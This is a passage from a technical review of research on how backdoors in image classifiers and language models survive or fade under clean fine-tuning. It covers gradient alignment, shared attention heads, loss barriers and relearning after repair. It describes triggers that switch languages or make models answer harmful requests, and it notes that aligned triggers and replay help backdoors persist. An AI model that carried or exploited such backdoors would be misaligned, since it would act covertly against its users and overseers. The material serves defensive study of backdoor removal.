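To show that overlap between backdoor and clean features predicts forgetting, researchers would have to measure the overlap before fine-tuning and then test the prediction on many backdoors. Doan and colleagues' results on rotated digits come closest, but they concern ordinary tasks rather than backdoors. Min and colleagues examined the features only after they saw fine-tuning remove backdoors at high poisoning rates and fail to at low ones, so mixed features are an explanation after the fact.

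The gradient angle would not have predicted that difference. When Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of a blended trigger, the angle was 73 degrees at 10% and 74 degrees at 1%.

More recent work also treats overlap mainly as an obstacle to removal. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study merged models, which combine the weight changes from several fine-tuned models. They argue that subtracting a backdoor's weight change often harms normal performance because that change is hard to separate from the ones clean tasks need. This suggests considerable overlap but does not show whether a particular backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

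A better forecast would account for the labels, for instance by using the sign of the cosine between the two loss gradients. Kurita and colleagues got mixed results from reducing the conflict between these gradients in BERT, so even this may not be enough over a long run.

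## Language-model triggers that share gradients or attention heads with ordinary tasks

A backdoor might also survive because it uses the same weights as ordinary tasks. Later training has to keep those weights working so that the model stays good at the tasks its users care about, which would also keep the backdoor working. Clean training would then have a large effect on the backdoor, mostly helping it survive, whereas the separate-features view holds that it has little effect.

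If a backdoor lasts because it is separate from the ordinary task the model learned alongside it, it should survive when the model forgets that task. If it lasts because it shares gradients or attention heads with the task, it should fade as the model forgets the task, and last longer when later training includes some of the task's clean data.

### How a clean training step changes the backdoor loss

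Let $g_b$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the backdoor loss $L_b$ and the clean loss $L_c$. A clean step moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_c$, so we can write the approximation used earlier for image backdoors as a dot product:

$$L_b(\theta - \eta\, g_c) - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_b \cdot g_c$$

Suppose the backdoor gradient is (3, 4) and the learning rate is 0.01. The effect of the step then depends on the clean gradient:

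| Clean gradient | Dot product | Change in backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | −0.24 | Reinforced |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| (−4, −3) | −24 | +0.24 | Weakened |

This first-order rule ignores curvature. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_c^{\top} H_b\, g_c$, where $H_b$ contains the second derivatives of the backdoor loss. For a well-learned backdoor, $g_b$ is close to zero and this term can be larger than the first-order term, so clean training can damage the backdoor even if the gradients are perpendicular or aligned.

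Clean and backdoor gradients that align before backdoor training may not align afterwards, and the training can even reverse their alignment. It minimizes $L_c + L_b$, and at the minimum the gradient of the sum is zero, so $g_b = -g_c$. Either both gradients are zero or they point in opposite directions. If they are opposite, the next small step on the same clean data raises the backdoor loss by about $\eta\,\|g_c\|^2$, however well they aligned before training. Real training runs usually stop before reaching the minimum, and the angles that Zhang and colleagues measured in image classifiers were all below 90 degrees.

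### Aligned and unaligned triggers in small language models

Cui and colleagues argue that a backdoor persists when its gradient aligns with the clean task's. They compared the rare-token trigger described earlier with one they chose for its alignment. The rare-token trigger had a gradient cosine similarity of 0.20 with the clean task, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model after fine-tuning. The aligned trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100% after the same fine-tuning.

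These are the only two cosines in the study, and the triggers may differ in other ways, such as how easily a model learns them. The plain backdoor also started at only 46% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so its fall to 0% is weak evidence of what happens to a backdoor that the model has learned well.

A third trigger allows a fairer comparison. The team chose it to make the backdoor easy to learn, without considering alignment. They fine-tuned each model for three passes over 5,000 clean reviews, then for three passes over a mixture of math problems, programming tasks, and some clean reviews.

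| Model | Trigger | ASR at the start | After clean reviews | After math and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Plain | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| | Easily learned | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| | Aligned | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | Easily learned | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | Aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Plain | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | Easily learned | 100% | 77% | 29% |
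| | Aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the easily learned and aligned backdoors both started with a 100% attack success rate. Fine-tuning on clean reviews reduced the easily learned backdoor's rate to 4% but left the aligned backdoor's at 100%, so initial success rates can't explain the difference. Alignment may explain it, but we can't check without a cosine similarity for the easily learned trigger.

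The aligned backdoor also survived in other tests on the same model. Its attack success rate was at least 98% when the team put the math and programming stage first, and 100% when they attached the backdoor to math problems instead of film reviews.

The easily learned backdoor's ASR in that model rose from 4% to 17% during the second stage, although none of the new data contained the trigger. This suggests that the clean reviews had suppressed part of the backdoor without erasing it. Retraining on a few triggered examples would have tested this, but the study did not do it.

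Backdoors may also persist for reasons other than alignment. The backdoor that the team wrote directly into the weights kept an attack success rate of about 50% in the two larger models through both stages. But if its target output was one of the two sentiment labels, a model with no backdoor might also score around 50%, and the study doesn't report that baseline.

### Why a cosine of 0.20 should not weaken a backdoor

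The plain backdoor lost 30 points of attack success rate during clean training. Cui and colleagues say that clean training conflicts with this backdoor because its gradient cosine is low. But the cosine is 0.20, and by the first-order rule a positive cosine means that a small clean step should strengthen the backdoor. If the gradients were equally long, the plain backdoor should have strengthened a third as fast as the aligned one. The image backdoor that survived Zhang and colleagues' long clean training undamaged also had a low cosine, about 0.3.

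One possible reason is that the team did not measure the cosine between gradients with respect to the weights. They used gradients with respect to the token vectors that the last layer produces. Call these $G_b$ and $G_c$. By the chain rule, the dot product over the weights is

$$g_b \cdot g_c = G_b^{\top} M\, G_c$$

where the matrix $M$ describes how a change in the weights moves both sets of token vectors together. The two cosines agree only under special conditions, for instance if $M$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and preserves all angles. Suppose $G_b = (2, 1)$ and $G_c = (1, -1)$. Their dot product is 1 and their cosine is 0.32, so they look mildly aligned. If $M$ multiplies the second coordinate by 9 and leaves the first unchanged, the dot product over the weights is 2 − 9 = −7, and a clean step weakens the backdoor.

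The timing of the measurement may matter too. The study defines alignment in the original model, before backdoor training, and does not report how it changed later.

The study also includes a theorem about longer training. It says that, if the clean loss does not rise,

$$L_b^{\text{after}} \le L_b^{\text{before}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G \cos\varphi$$

Here $\Delta$ is a limit on how far the weights move, $\varphi$ is the angle between the token-vector gradients, $G$ is an upper limit on their length, and $\beta$ and $\upsilon$ are constants. As $\Delta$ grows, the $\Delta^2$ term eventually exceeds the last term, so the bound rules out a rise in backdoor loss only while $\Delta$ is below $2\upsilon G\cos\varphi/\beta$. This threshold is three times as large for a cosine of 0.60 as for a cosine of 0.20. That could explain how a backdoor with a positive cosine fades,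 since fine-tuning might have moved the weights past the smaller threshold but not the larger one.

But the proof wrongly replaces the actual length of the backdoor gradient with its upper limit $G$ in a subtracted term, which makes the bound lower than the argument allows. For a well-learned backdoor, the true gradient is nearly zero, so alignment gives almost no guaranteed protection. The appendix by Cui and colleagues also treats the whole change in weights as a single step along the clean gradient, whereas a real fine-tuning run takes many steps in changing directions.

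The experiments therefore show that the choice of trigger can greatly affect persistence, but they do not establish that gradient alignment is the cause. Measuring the cosine over the weights for many triggers, before and during clean fine-tuning, would be a better test.

### Replaying clean data from the original task

People who fine-tune a model on new tasks often use replay, which means mixing in examples from an old task to keep the model from forgetting it. The team tested how replay affects the aligned backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding 2,000 clean film reviews to the math and programming stage. They also tried freezing part of the network without adding any reviews.

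| Method | ASR | Accuracy on clean reviews | Accuracy on programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update all weights | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| Update all weights, with replay | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Freeze part of the network | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Without replay, the model lost some of its ability to classify reviews, and the backdoor weakened too. Replay helped preserve both, as the sharing view predicts. Ordinary precautions against forgetting can therefore also protect a backdoor.

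However, the clean reviews may have protected the backdoor by holding the relevant weights near their old values, as freezing did, rather than by reinforcing it. Freezing kept the ASR at 100% with no reviews, so the backdoor could survive without reinforcement from the clean task. The backdoor also has to work on film reviews, so a model that partly loses the ability to recognize the task might stop giving the backdoor response even if the trigger's weights are intact.

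Other backdoors weakened even when the clean task stayed intact. In LLaMA3.2-1B, accuracy on clean reviews was 94% before and after the second stage, which included replay, but the easily learned backdoor's ASR fell from 77% to 29%. That backdoor must have depended on something that the clean reviews did not preserve. Isolating the effect of alignment would require testing aligned and unaligned backdoors both with and without replay, but the team tested only the aligned one without replay.

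Clean data can also strengthen a triggered behavior while a model is first learning it. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples to 10,000 poisoned ones increased a model's preference for owls on prompts with a trigger name, but only when the poisoned examples included that name. The clean examples may have helped the model associate the preference with the name. Later fine-tuning is a different process because its data contains no triggered examples.

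The kind of clean data also seemed to matter in that work. In another experiment, the trigger was supposed to make the model answer in German. When the training mixture included 10,000 instructions with answers from the original model, the trigger produced German 28% of the time on average (16% to 52% across five runs). With the answers that came with the instructions, the average was 10% (2% to 18% across five runs). This might be because a model's own answers produce smaller errors in training and so change its weights less.

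### Attention heads in the Gaperon models

Gradients show what a training step would change, but not which parts of a network the backdoor uses. To identify those parts, researchers have studied *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. Its developers added training documents in which English text changes to French or German after a sequence of three Latin words, and the models learned to switch languages after that sequence.

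Attention layers in language models of this kind move information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each collecting its own information from earlier tokens. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to look for the heads that respond to the triggers in models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity during one run with activity recorded in another.

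They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, made of other Latin words and with as many tokens as the real trigger. They recorded the probability of the first token in a French continuation. Then they ran the same input again with one head's output replaced by its average output on passages that contained the real trigger. If the French token became more likely, that head carried information that distinguished the real trigger from the fake one.

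To find the heads that normally control the output language, they repeated the procedure with replacement activity from French passages instead of passages with a trigger. They took the ten heads with the largest effects in each experiment and compared the two lists.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across both. Across models and languages, the index for trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Each list had ten heads, so the lists shared between three heads (3/17) and six (6/14). In the 8-billion-weight model, they shared five heads for French and six for German.

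If the lists were random selections from that model's 1,024 heads, they would share only about 0.1 heads on average. But this baseline is easy to exceed, because some heads may strongly influence many kinds of output and would appear near the top of any such list. Comparing the lists with the heads for an unrelated behavior would show how much of the overlap is specific to language.

The shared heads also produced similar outputs with a trigger and on ordinary text in the same language. For the head with the strongest overlap in each model, the cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Cosine similarities between French and German outputs were closer to zero.

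Evidence that the model needs these heads is weaker. Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared heads and measured how much this worsened the model's predictions of the continuation, compared with removing random heads. For German, predictions became clearly worse, both with the trigger and in ordinary text. For French, removing the heads had almost no effect in the two larger models. The team attributes this to these models having seen so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. If so, the French trigger can probably work through them too.

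### From shared heads to survival

Lasnier and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, so their study does not show that sharing heads makes a backdoor last. They discuss what the overlap means for detecting and removing backdoors. The argument about survival is an inference. If users need a model to keep writing French, later training should preserve the heads that produce French, including those the trigger uses.

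Even if that is right, it covers only part of the backdoor, because the model must also recognize the trigger, which ordinary French doesn't require. Layer-by-layer patching showed that information about the trigger forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth, well before most of the shared heads. Fine-tuning could disrupt this recognition, or its connection to the later heads, without harming the model's French.

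*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the signal through the 8-billion-weight model in more detail. About ten heads in the early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position of the input. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the total effect. The order of the trigger's three words hardly matters, except that reversing it completely lowers the success rate from 99% to 70%. Scrambling the tokens within and across words nearly stops the trigger from working.

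In the middle layers, the trigger's signal looks unlike ordinary French. Linear probes trained to tell French from English using the network's internal activity recognized normal French in every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Yet replacing the activity at the last position in any of those layers stopped the trigger from working, so the signal must have been there. In the final layer, a feed-forward block turned the signal into a preference for French words. That block accounted for about 62% of the total effect, while the largest contribution from any attention layer was about 22%.

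Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal crosses the middle layers perpendicular to the natural direction for French. This is uncertain because they could not find a stable direction for French in many of those layers, so the angle between it and the signal is not well defined there. The probe results show only that the signal differs from what the probes learned from 30 pairs of sentences.

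The same backdoor therefore seems to combine separation and sharing. The dot product in the first-order rule is a sum over weights, so we can split it by layer:

$$g_b \cdot g_c = \sum_{\ell} g_b^{(\ell)} \cdot g_c^{(\ell)}$$

Fine-tuning might barely affect the backdoor through layers that handle the trigger separately, but through layers that also produce ordinary French it might greatly strengthen or weaken the backdoor, depending on the clean data. Training on French answers might strengthen the shared output layers, while training the model to answer French questions in English might weaken them. Overlap with clean features can likewise help or harm an image backdoor, depending on what the new examples teach.

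One could test this by fine-tuning some copies of a Gaperon model on English alone and others on a mixture of English and French. If shared output layers determine survival, the trigger should weaken most in the copies that lose most of their French. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a similar English-to-German backdoor in the Pythia models, so the test could be repeated in a second model family, but the model would need to know the target language well. Kulumba and colleagues could not analyze Gaperon's German trigger reliably, and they estimate that German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text.

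### Different backdoors with the same effect

Backdoors can also share mechanisms with each other. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The triggers were nonsense words, literary styles or sentence structures. For each trigger, the team measured the average change it caused in the model's internal activity. From the middle layers onward, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8.

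Similar activity could reflect similar outputs, since all these triggers make the model comply. An intervention gives stronger evidence. The team took a Llama model with a backdoor triggered by Shakespearean style, added a second backdoor triggered by a nonsense word, and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing that word. The attack success rate of the Shakespearean backdoor fell from 93% to 7%. Fine-tuning on refusals without any trigger left it at 88%, so refusal training alone cannot explain most of the drop.

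The result was less informative when the original trigger was also a nonsense word. The ASR fell from 84% to 1%, but before the team trained the model on the second word, that word set off the original backdoor 33% of the time, compared with 5% for requests without a trigger. The model may have treated the two words as versions of the same trigger. This explanation is less likely for the Shakespearean backdoor, which the nonsense word set off only 9% of the time.

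The shared mechanism seems to depend on what the backdoors do. Iwahana and colleagues found that removing a backdoor that inserts insults did not reliably remove one that makes the model answer harmful requests.

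## Low-loss paths and barriers between backdoored and repaired models

The loss-landscape explanation concerns where clean training can move a backdoored model's weights and whether the backdoor still works there. Gradients and attention heads, by contrast, describe the model at a single setting of its weights. To study the landscape, researchers connect two trained networks by a path through weight space and measure the loss along it.

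### Measuring the loss between two networks

The simplest path is a straight line. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two networks with the same architecture, the point $(1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B$ is itself a network, a fraction $t$ of the way from A to B. For two networks with about the same loss, *BUMP* (2026) uses a definition of the loss barrier that comes from Frankle and colleagues (2020):

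$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0 \le t \le 1} L\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big)$$

A network with two hidden neurons and no activation function outputs $v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$ for an input of 1. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Network A uses only the first neuron, with weights $(v_1, w_1, v_2, w_2) = (1, 1, 0, 0)$, and network B uses only the second, with weights $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. Both output 1 and have zero loss. Halfway along the straight line between them, all four weights are 0.5, so the output is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. The loss is highest at this point, so the barrier is 0.125.

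A curve can go around it. The usual choice is a quadratic Bézier curve, which bends toward a third set of weights, $\theta_C$:

$$(1-t)^2\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\theta_C + t^2\theta_B$$

Researchers train the curve by keeping its ends fixed and adjusting $\theta_C$ to lower the loss at randomly chosen values of $t$. In the example, setting all four weights in $\theta_C$ to 0.91 keeps the loss below 0.0003 along the whole curve. Mode connectivity is the finding that simple low-loss curves often join separately trained networks.

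Networks A and B compute the same function and differ only in the order of their neurons. A loss barrier on the straight line between two networks' weights therefore doesn't show that the networks behave differently, unless someone has first reordered the neurons of one to match the other.

### Barriers and flat regions

Papers on backdoors sometimes say that fine-tuning is trapped or cannot escape a basin. This could mean that a barrier of high clean loss surrounds the backdoored model, or only that the clean loss is flat around the model, so nothing moves the weights away.

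Consider a model with one weight $w$, whose clean loss is $(w^2-1)^2$ and whose backdoor works whenever $w$ is negative. The loss is 0 for the backdoored model at $w = -1$ and the repaired model at $w = 1$, but it rises to 1 at the barrier between them, $w = 0$. Gradient descent with small steps from −0.5 moves to −1, so the backdoor survives. A large step can cross the barrier. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes the weight from −2 to 0.4, and it then settles at 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight goes from −2 to −1.

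The two-weight model from earlier has a flat region instead. For the clean input (1, 0) with a target of 1, the clean loss is zero at the backdoored weights (1, −3), at the backdoor-free weights (1, 0) and everywhere on the line between them. Clean training leaves the weights at (1, −3) at any learning rate, but adding a weak regularizer such as weight decay would gradually remove the backdoor with little increase in clean loss.

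To distinguish these cases, researchers need to plot the clean loss along paths from a backdoored model to a repaired one. A single path without a rise shows that no barrier surrounds the backdoored model. A rise on one path doesn't prove that there is a barrier, because another path may avoid it. The backdoor loss can't distinguish the cases, because it must rise on every path to a model without the backdoor.

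### Curves between two backdoored models

In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained curves between pairs of backdoored image classifiers. Both networks in each pair had learned from the same data, in which 10% of the images had a small pattern in the bottom right corner and the attacker's label. The team trained each curve on a limited number of clean images, then measured clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) along it.

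On CIFAR-10, the networks at the two ends of the curve classified 85% and 87% of clean images correctly and had ASRs of at least 98%. Between about $t$ = 0.1 and $t$ = 0.9, the trigger hardly worked. The network at $t$ = 0.1 is a weighted average of the first end (81%), $\theta_C$ (18%) and the second end (1%).

The table compares networks near one end of the curve with networks given ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images. SVHN is a data set of photographed house numbers.

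| Data set and number of clean images | Curve: clean accuracy | Curve: ASR | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| SVHN, 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| SVHN, 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |
| SVHN, 50 | 82% | 16% | 76% | 60% |

Fine-tuning removed the CIFAR-10 backdoor as well as the curve did, but it lowered accuracy somewhat. The backdoor survived fine-tuning to any great extent only on SVHN. This may be because the SVHN network already classified about 95% of clean images correctly, so its errors during fine-tuning were probably smaller, but the two tests also used different architectures, which could explain the difference.

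Zhao and colleagues plotted both clean error and attack failure, so their results help show whether there is a barrier. On a curve trained with 2,500 clean images, a network with almost no backdoor lay close to the backdoored one and was slightly more accurate. This suggests a flat region rather than a barrier, at least for a patch trigger. With 50 images, clean accuracy at the same point on the curve was 22 points lower than at the nearer endpoint, so clean error does rise along a curve trained on too little data.

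Random movement did not find these networks. When the team added random noise to the weights of the CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy fell below 25% while ASR stayed above 90%. (A damaged network that assigned most images to the target class would give similar figures, so this need not mean that the backdoor was sturdier than the clean behavior.)

Low clean loss also does not determine whether the backdoor survives. In another test, an attacker who expected this defense prepared two models joined by a curve on which every network was backdoored. A new curve trained on clean images still passed through networks with a low ASR. The same two models could therefore be joined through networks with or without the backdoor.

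### Why a clean curve can lose the backdoor

The curve may lose the backdoor because of how it is initialized. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) initializes $\theta_C$ at the midpoint between the two endpoints, so the curve begins as a straight line. If that line crosses a barrier, the networks in the middle initially perform badly on both clean and triggered inputs. Their large errors on clean data then drive training to restore the clean behavior, but nothing in that data restores the backdoor.

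If this is right, a curve between two models with no barrier between them should leave the backdoor in place, because the networks in the middle already classify clean inputs well. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* when they joined a backdoored ResNet-18 to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself. The backdoor, SSBA, uses a trigger that differs from image to image. The loss on triggered images stayed low along the whole curve, meaning the backdoor kept working. Zhao and colleagues had reported success with the same procedure against a patch trigger.

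Peng and colleagues then replaced the fine-tuned copy with a copy of the original model in which they had only reordered the neurons. As in the two-neuron example, reordering doesn't change the output for any input, so both ends of the new curve had the same backdoor. Yet after they trained the curve on clean images, the loss on triggered images was much higher in the middle than at the ends.

This result is less favorable to the idea of a flat region, because the networks in the middle also lost some clean performance. To recover it, the team trained a second curve from the middle network back to an aligned copy of the backdoored one. Leaving the region where the backdoor works raised the clean loss on the first curve, though other routes out may not raise it.

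### The "backdoor region"

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at the route that fine-tuning itself takes. They fine-tuned four backdoored image classifiers on all the clean data they had, drew a straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, and continued it for the same distance again:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{\text{init}} + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

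Wei and colleagues plotted the clean loss and the backdoor loss along the line from the original model ($t$ = 0) to the fine-tuned one ($t$ = 1). The clean loss fell for all four backdoors. The backdoor loss stayed low for three of them, and only the BadNets patch stopped working. They describe the other three models as trapped in a "backdoor region".

But just beyond $t$ = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and ASR fell, while the clean loss hardly changed. If there had been a barrier, the clean loss would have risen there. Fine-tuning apparently stopped because it had reached a low point in the clean loss, beyond which the loss was nearly flat. Calling the model "trapped" is misleading, since moving slightly further in the same direction would have weakened the backdoor.

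Wei and colleagues explain the rise with a second-order approximation. If the original weights are a minimum of the backdoor loss $L_b$, its gradient there is zero, and

$$L_b(\theta_t) - L_b(\theta_{\text{init}}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

where $d = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}}$ and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the backdoor loss. Doubling the distance quadruples the rise, so an increase of 0.05 at the fine-tuned model becomes 0.2 at $t$ = 2. How soon the backdoor fails depends on how sharply its loss curves along $d$. A minimum can also have directions with no curvature at all, and moving along those would not weaken the backdoor.

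The team's method, D3, supplies the missing push. It fine-tunes the network while rewarding distance between the weights of its linear layers and their original values, and it penalizes clean loss above a small threshold. The following results are for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, with clean data amounting to 5% of the training set:

| Backdoor | ASR at the start | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after D3 | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after D3 |
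|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.9% | 96.1% | 0.2% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| Low Frequency | 99.3% | 78.4% | 1.3% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| WaNet | 89.7% | 17.1% | 0.04% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| Input-aware | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| BadNets | 95.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 90.0% | 90.8% |

For the Blended backdoor, D3 found a network with almost the same clean accuracy and almost no backdoor. Training could reach such networks, but minimizing the clean loss alone did not lead to them. The table doesn't show whether the loss rose slightly along D3's path, which its penalty allows.

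The table also shows that the backdoor region is far from universal. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly removed the BadNets and Input-aware backdoors, as well as a backdoor with a striped trigger that isn't in the table. But Input-aware was one of the three backdoors that survived fine-tuning in the line experiment. The two experiments used different amounts of clean data and may have differed in other settings, so whether a given backdoor survives seems to depend on details of the fine-tuning.

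### Models that rely on different features

The same question arises for patterns that a model learns to rely on by accident. An image classifier may recognize cows partly by the grass behind them, and its owner might try to correct this by fine-tuning it on pictures without grass. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested a controlled version of this situation. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, at a position that depended on the class, so that a network could determine the label from either the box or the original picture.

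They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' predictions unaffected. A model that relies on the box and one that relies on the picture are dissimilar, because moving the box disrupts only the first model's predictions. The team could join such models by a low-loss curve but not by a low-loss straight line, even after reordering the neurons. They conjecture that if no low-loss straight line joins two models after reordering, the models must rely on different features.

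The converse does not hold because, as Lubana and colleagues point out, a straight line of low loss joins any two exact solutions of a linear problem, even if they use different features. The line from (1, −3) to (1, 0) in the two-weight model is an example.

The team then took a model trained with boxes on 60% of the images and fine-tuned it at a medium learning rate on 2,500 images without boxes. The fine-tuned model classified 76% of box-free images correctly. But when an image from one class had a box in the position for another, the model predicted the box's class 83% of the time. With fine-tuning at a small learning rate, it did so 90% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught the model to classify images without the box but had left its reliance on the box mostly intact.

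Longer fine-tuning runs gave similar results. After training at a small or medium learning rate, accuracy on images with boxes stayed high along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned models, and both models still relied on the box. After training at a large learning rate, the line crossed a barrier and the fine-tuned model ignored the box.

The plot shows that the large learning rate produced a different kind of model, but it doesn't show that the loss on box-free images rose during fine-tuning. The barrier appeared in accuracy on images with boxes, which fine-tuning never used, and fine-tuning doesn't follow the straight line between its start and its end. Large steps may have been needed to cross a barrier, or they may just have moved the model faster across a gently sloping region.

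At small learning rates, fine-tuning changed which features the model used only when every original training image had a box. Such a model had learned nothing about the pictures themselves, so it made large errors on box-free images and had to change to fit them. A model that already does well without the box has no such errors to correct, and a backdoored model with high clean accuracy similarly has few to correct on clean data.

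Lubana and colleagues also used barriers in training. Their method raises the loss on the line back to the original model and pulls together the average features of images with and without boxes. Models trained this way followed a contradictory box about 9% of the time, which is roughly chance for ten classes. But the method needs images with boxes, so this result does not show that clean data alone could have done the same.

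### How quickly repaired models relearn

A model can leave the region where its backdoor works and still be close to that region. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, by Min, Qin and colleagues, measured this by retraining repaired image classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images. The number of these images with triggers was less than 1% of the number in the original training data, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning.

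Five repair methods had brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, but the backdoor came back quickly with retraining after all of them. Models repaired by Adversarial Neuron Pruning recovered about 82 points of ASR on average, and those repaired by the team's own Feature Shift Tuning recovered about 85. ASR stayed low after the same retraining in models that had never been backdoored. Feature Shift Tuning's near-zero ASR in the earlier experiments therefore came mostly from suppressing the backdoor rather than removing it.

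Training on real triggered images with correct labels worked much better. In ResNet-18 models with 5% poisoning, it reduced the average attack success rate to 1.3%, and retraining raised it only to 2.2%.

To explain the difference, the team plotted backdoor error, or 1 minus ASR, along the straight line from each backdoored model to its repaired version. They found what they call error barriers and concluded that the two models are in separate basins. But backdoor error has to rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between these models, and the barrier formula would give about 0.5 even if the rise were perfectly steady. The plots don't show whether clean loss rises along the line, so they can't show that a barrier keeps clean fine-tuning from removing a backdoor.

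Mixing the backdoored and repaired models shows how far each repair had moved from the backdoor. After repair with ordinary methods, the attack success rate climbed above 20% once the backdoored model contributed more than half of the mixture. After repair with correctly labeled triggered images, the backdoor did not return until that model's share exceeded 80%.

The team then developed a method to increase this distance. Path-Aware Minimization computes each gradient at a point slightly back toward the backdoored model and applies it to the current weights. In the same ResNet-18 models, it reduced the average ASR to 2.2%, and retraining raised it to only 4.6%. The method trains on reconstructed triggers with correct labels. Models repaired by an earlier method that used such reconstructions without the backward step relearned the backdoor quickly, so the step seems to have helped. *Rethinking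 Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that Path-Aware Minimization is less effective against backdoors whose triggers are hard to reconstruct, including those with low orthogonality to the clean task.

### Evidence from language models

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) cites work that found low-loss paths between language models as well as between image classifiers. Lubana and colleagues describe a study by Juneja and colleagues in which text classifiers with no straight low-loss path between them relied on different features of the text. These results do not concern backdoors, and the closest evidence from backdoored language models comes from relearning.

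Fu and Gao compared several ways of editing a backdoor out of LoRA adapters, including versions of Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning. With the standard methods, the attack success rate returned to between 92% and 100% after one pass over five triggered examples. Applying a projection to both of the adapter's matrices limited it to 49%, but a second pass raised it to 100%.

Weights that a repair leaves unchanged can explain why a backdoor returns quickly, without reference to basins. An adapter multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and then by a matrix $B$. If a defender removes the backdoor's direction from $B$ alone, $A$ still responds to the trigger. The gradient for $B$ on a triggered example is the output error times that response, so training can start restoring the missing direction at the first step. Similarly, an image classifier's earlier layers can still detect the trigger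 after its output layer stops using the trigger's features. Fast relearning is thus evidence that part of the backdoor remains, but not evidence of a barrier in the clean loss.

Another test by Fu and Gao complicates the use of distance as a measure of repair. They took the adapter that, after training on harmless examples, had resisted a new backdoor, and randomly rotated its output directions. The rotation preserved the overall size of the adapter's weight change and all its singular values, but ASR after two passes rose from 42% to 100%. The resistance had come from the direction of the weight change, since an equally large change in a random direction gave no protection.

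To test this directly in a language model, researchers would need a backdoored model, a copy fine-tuned on clean text, and a copy trained to give ordinary answers when the trigger is present. They could plot clean loss and backdoor loss separately along straight lines and trained curves connecting the three models. If clean loss stayed flat all the way to the third model, a small penalty for staying close to the original weights along a direction that affects the trigger response should remove the backdoor where longer clean training does not.

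## Sharp and flat minima as predictors of forgetting

Clean fine-tuning can move a model out of the region where its backdoor works even if no barrier in the clean loss surrounds that region. How soon this happens depends on the drift of the weights and the curvature of the backdoor loss $L_b$. For a model at a minimum of $L_b$, Wei and colleagues' second-order approximation takes a simple form:

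$$L_b(\theta + d) - L_b(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$$

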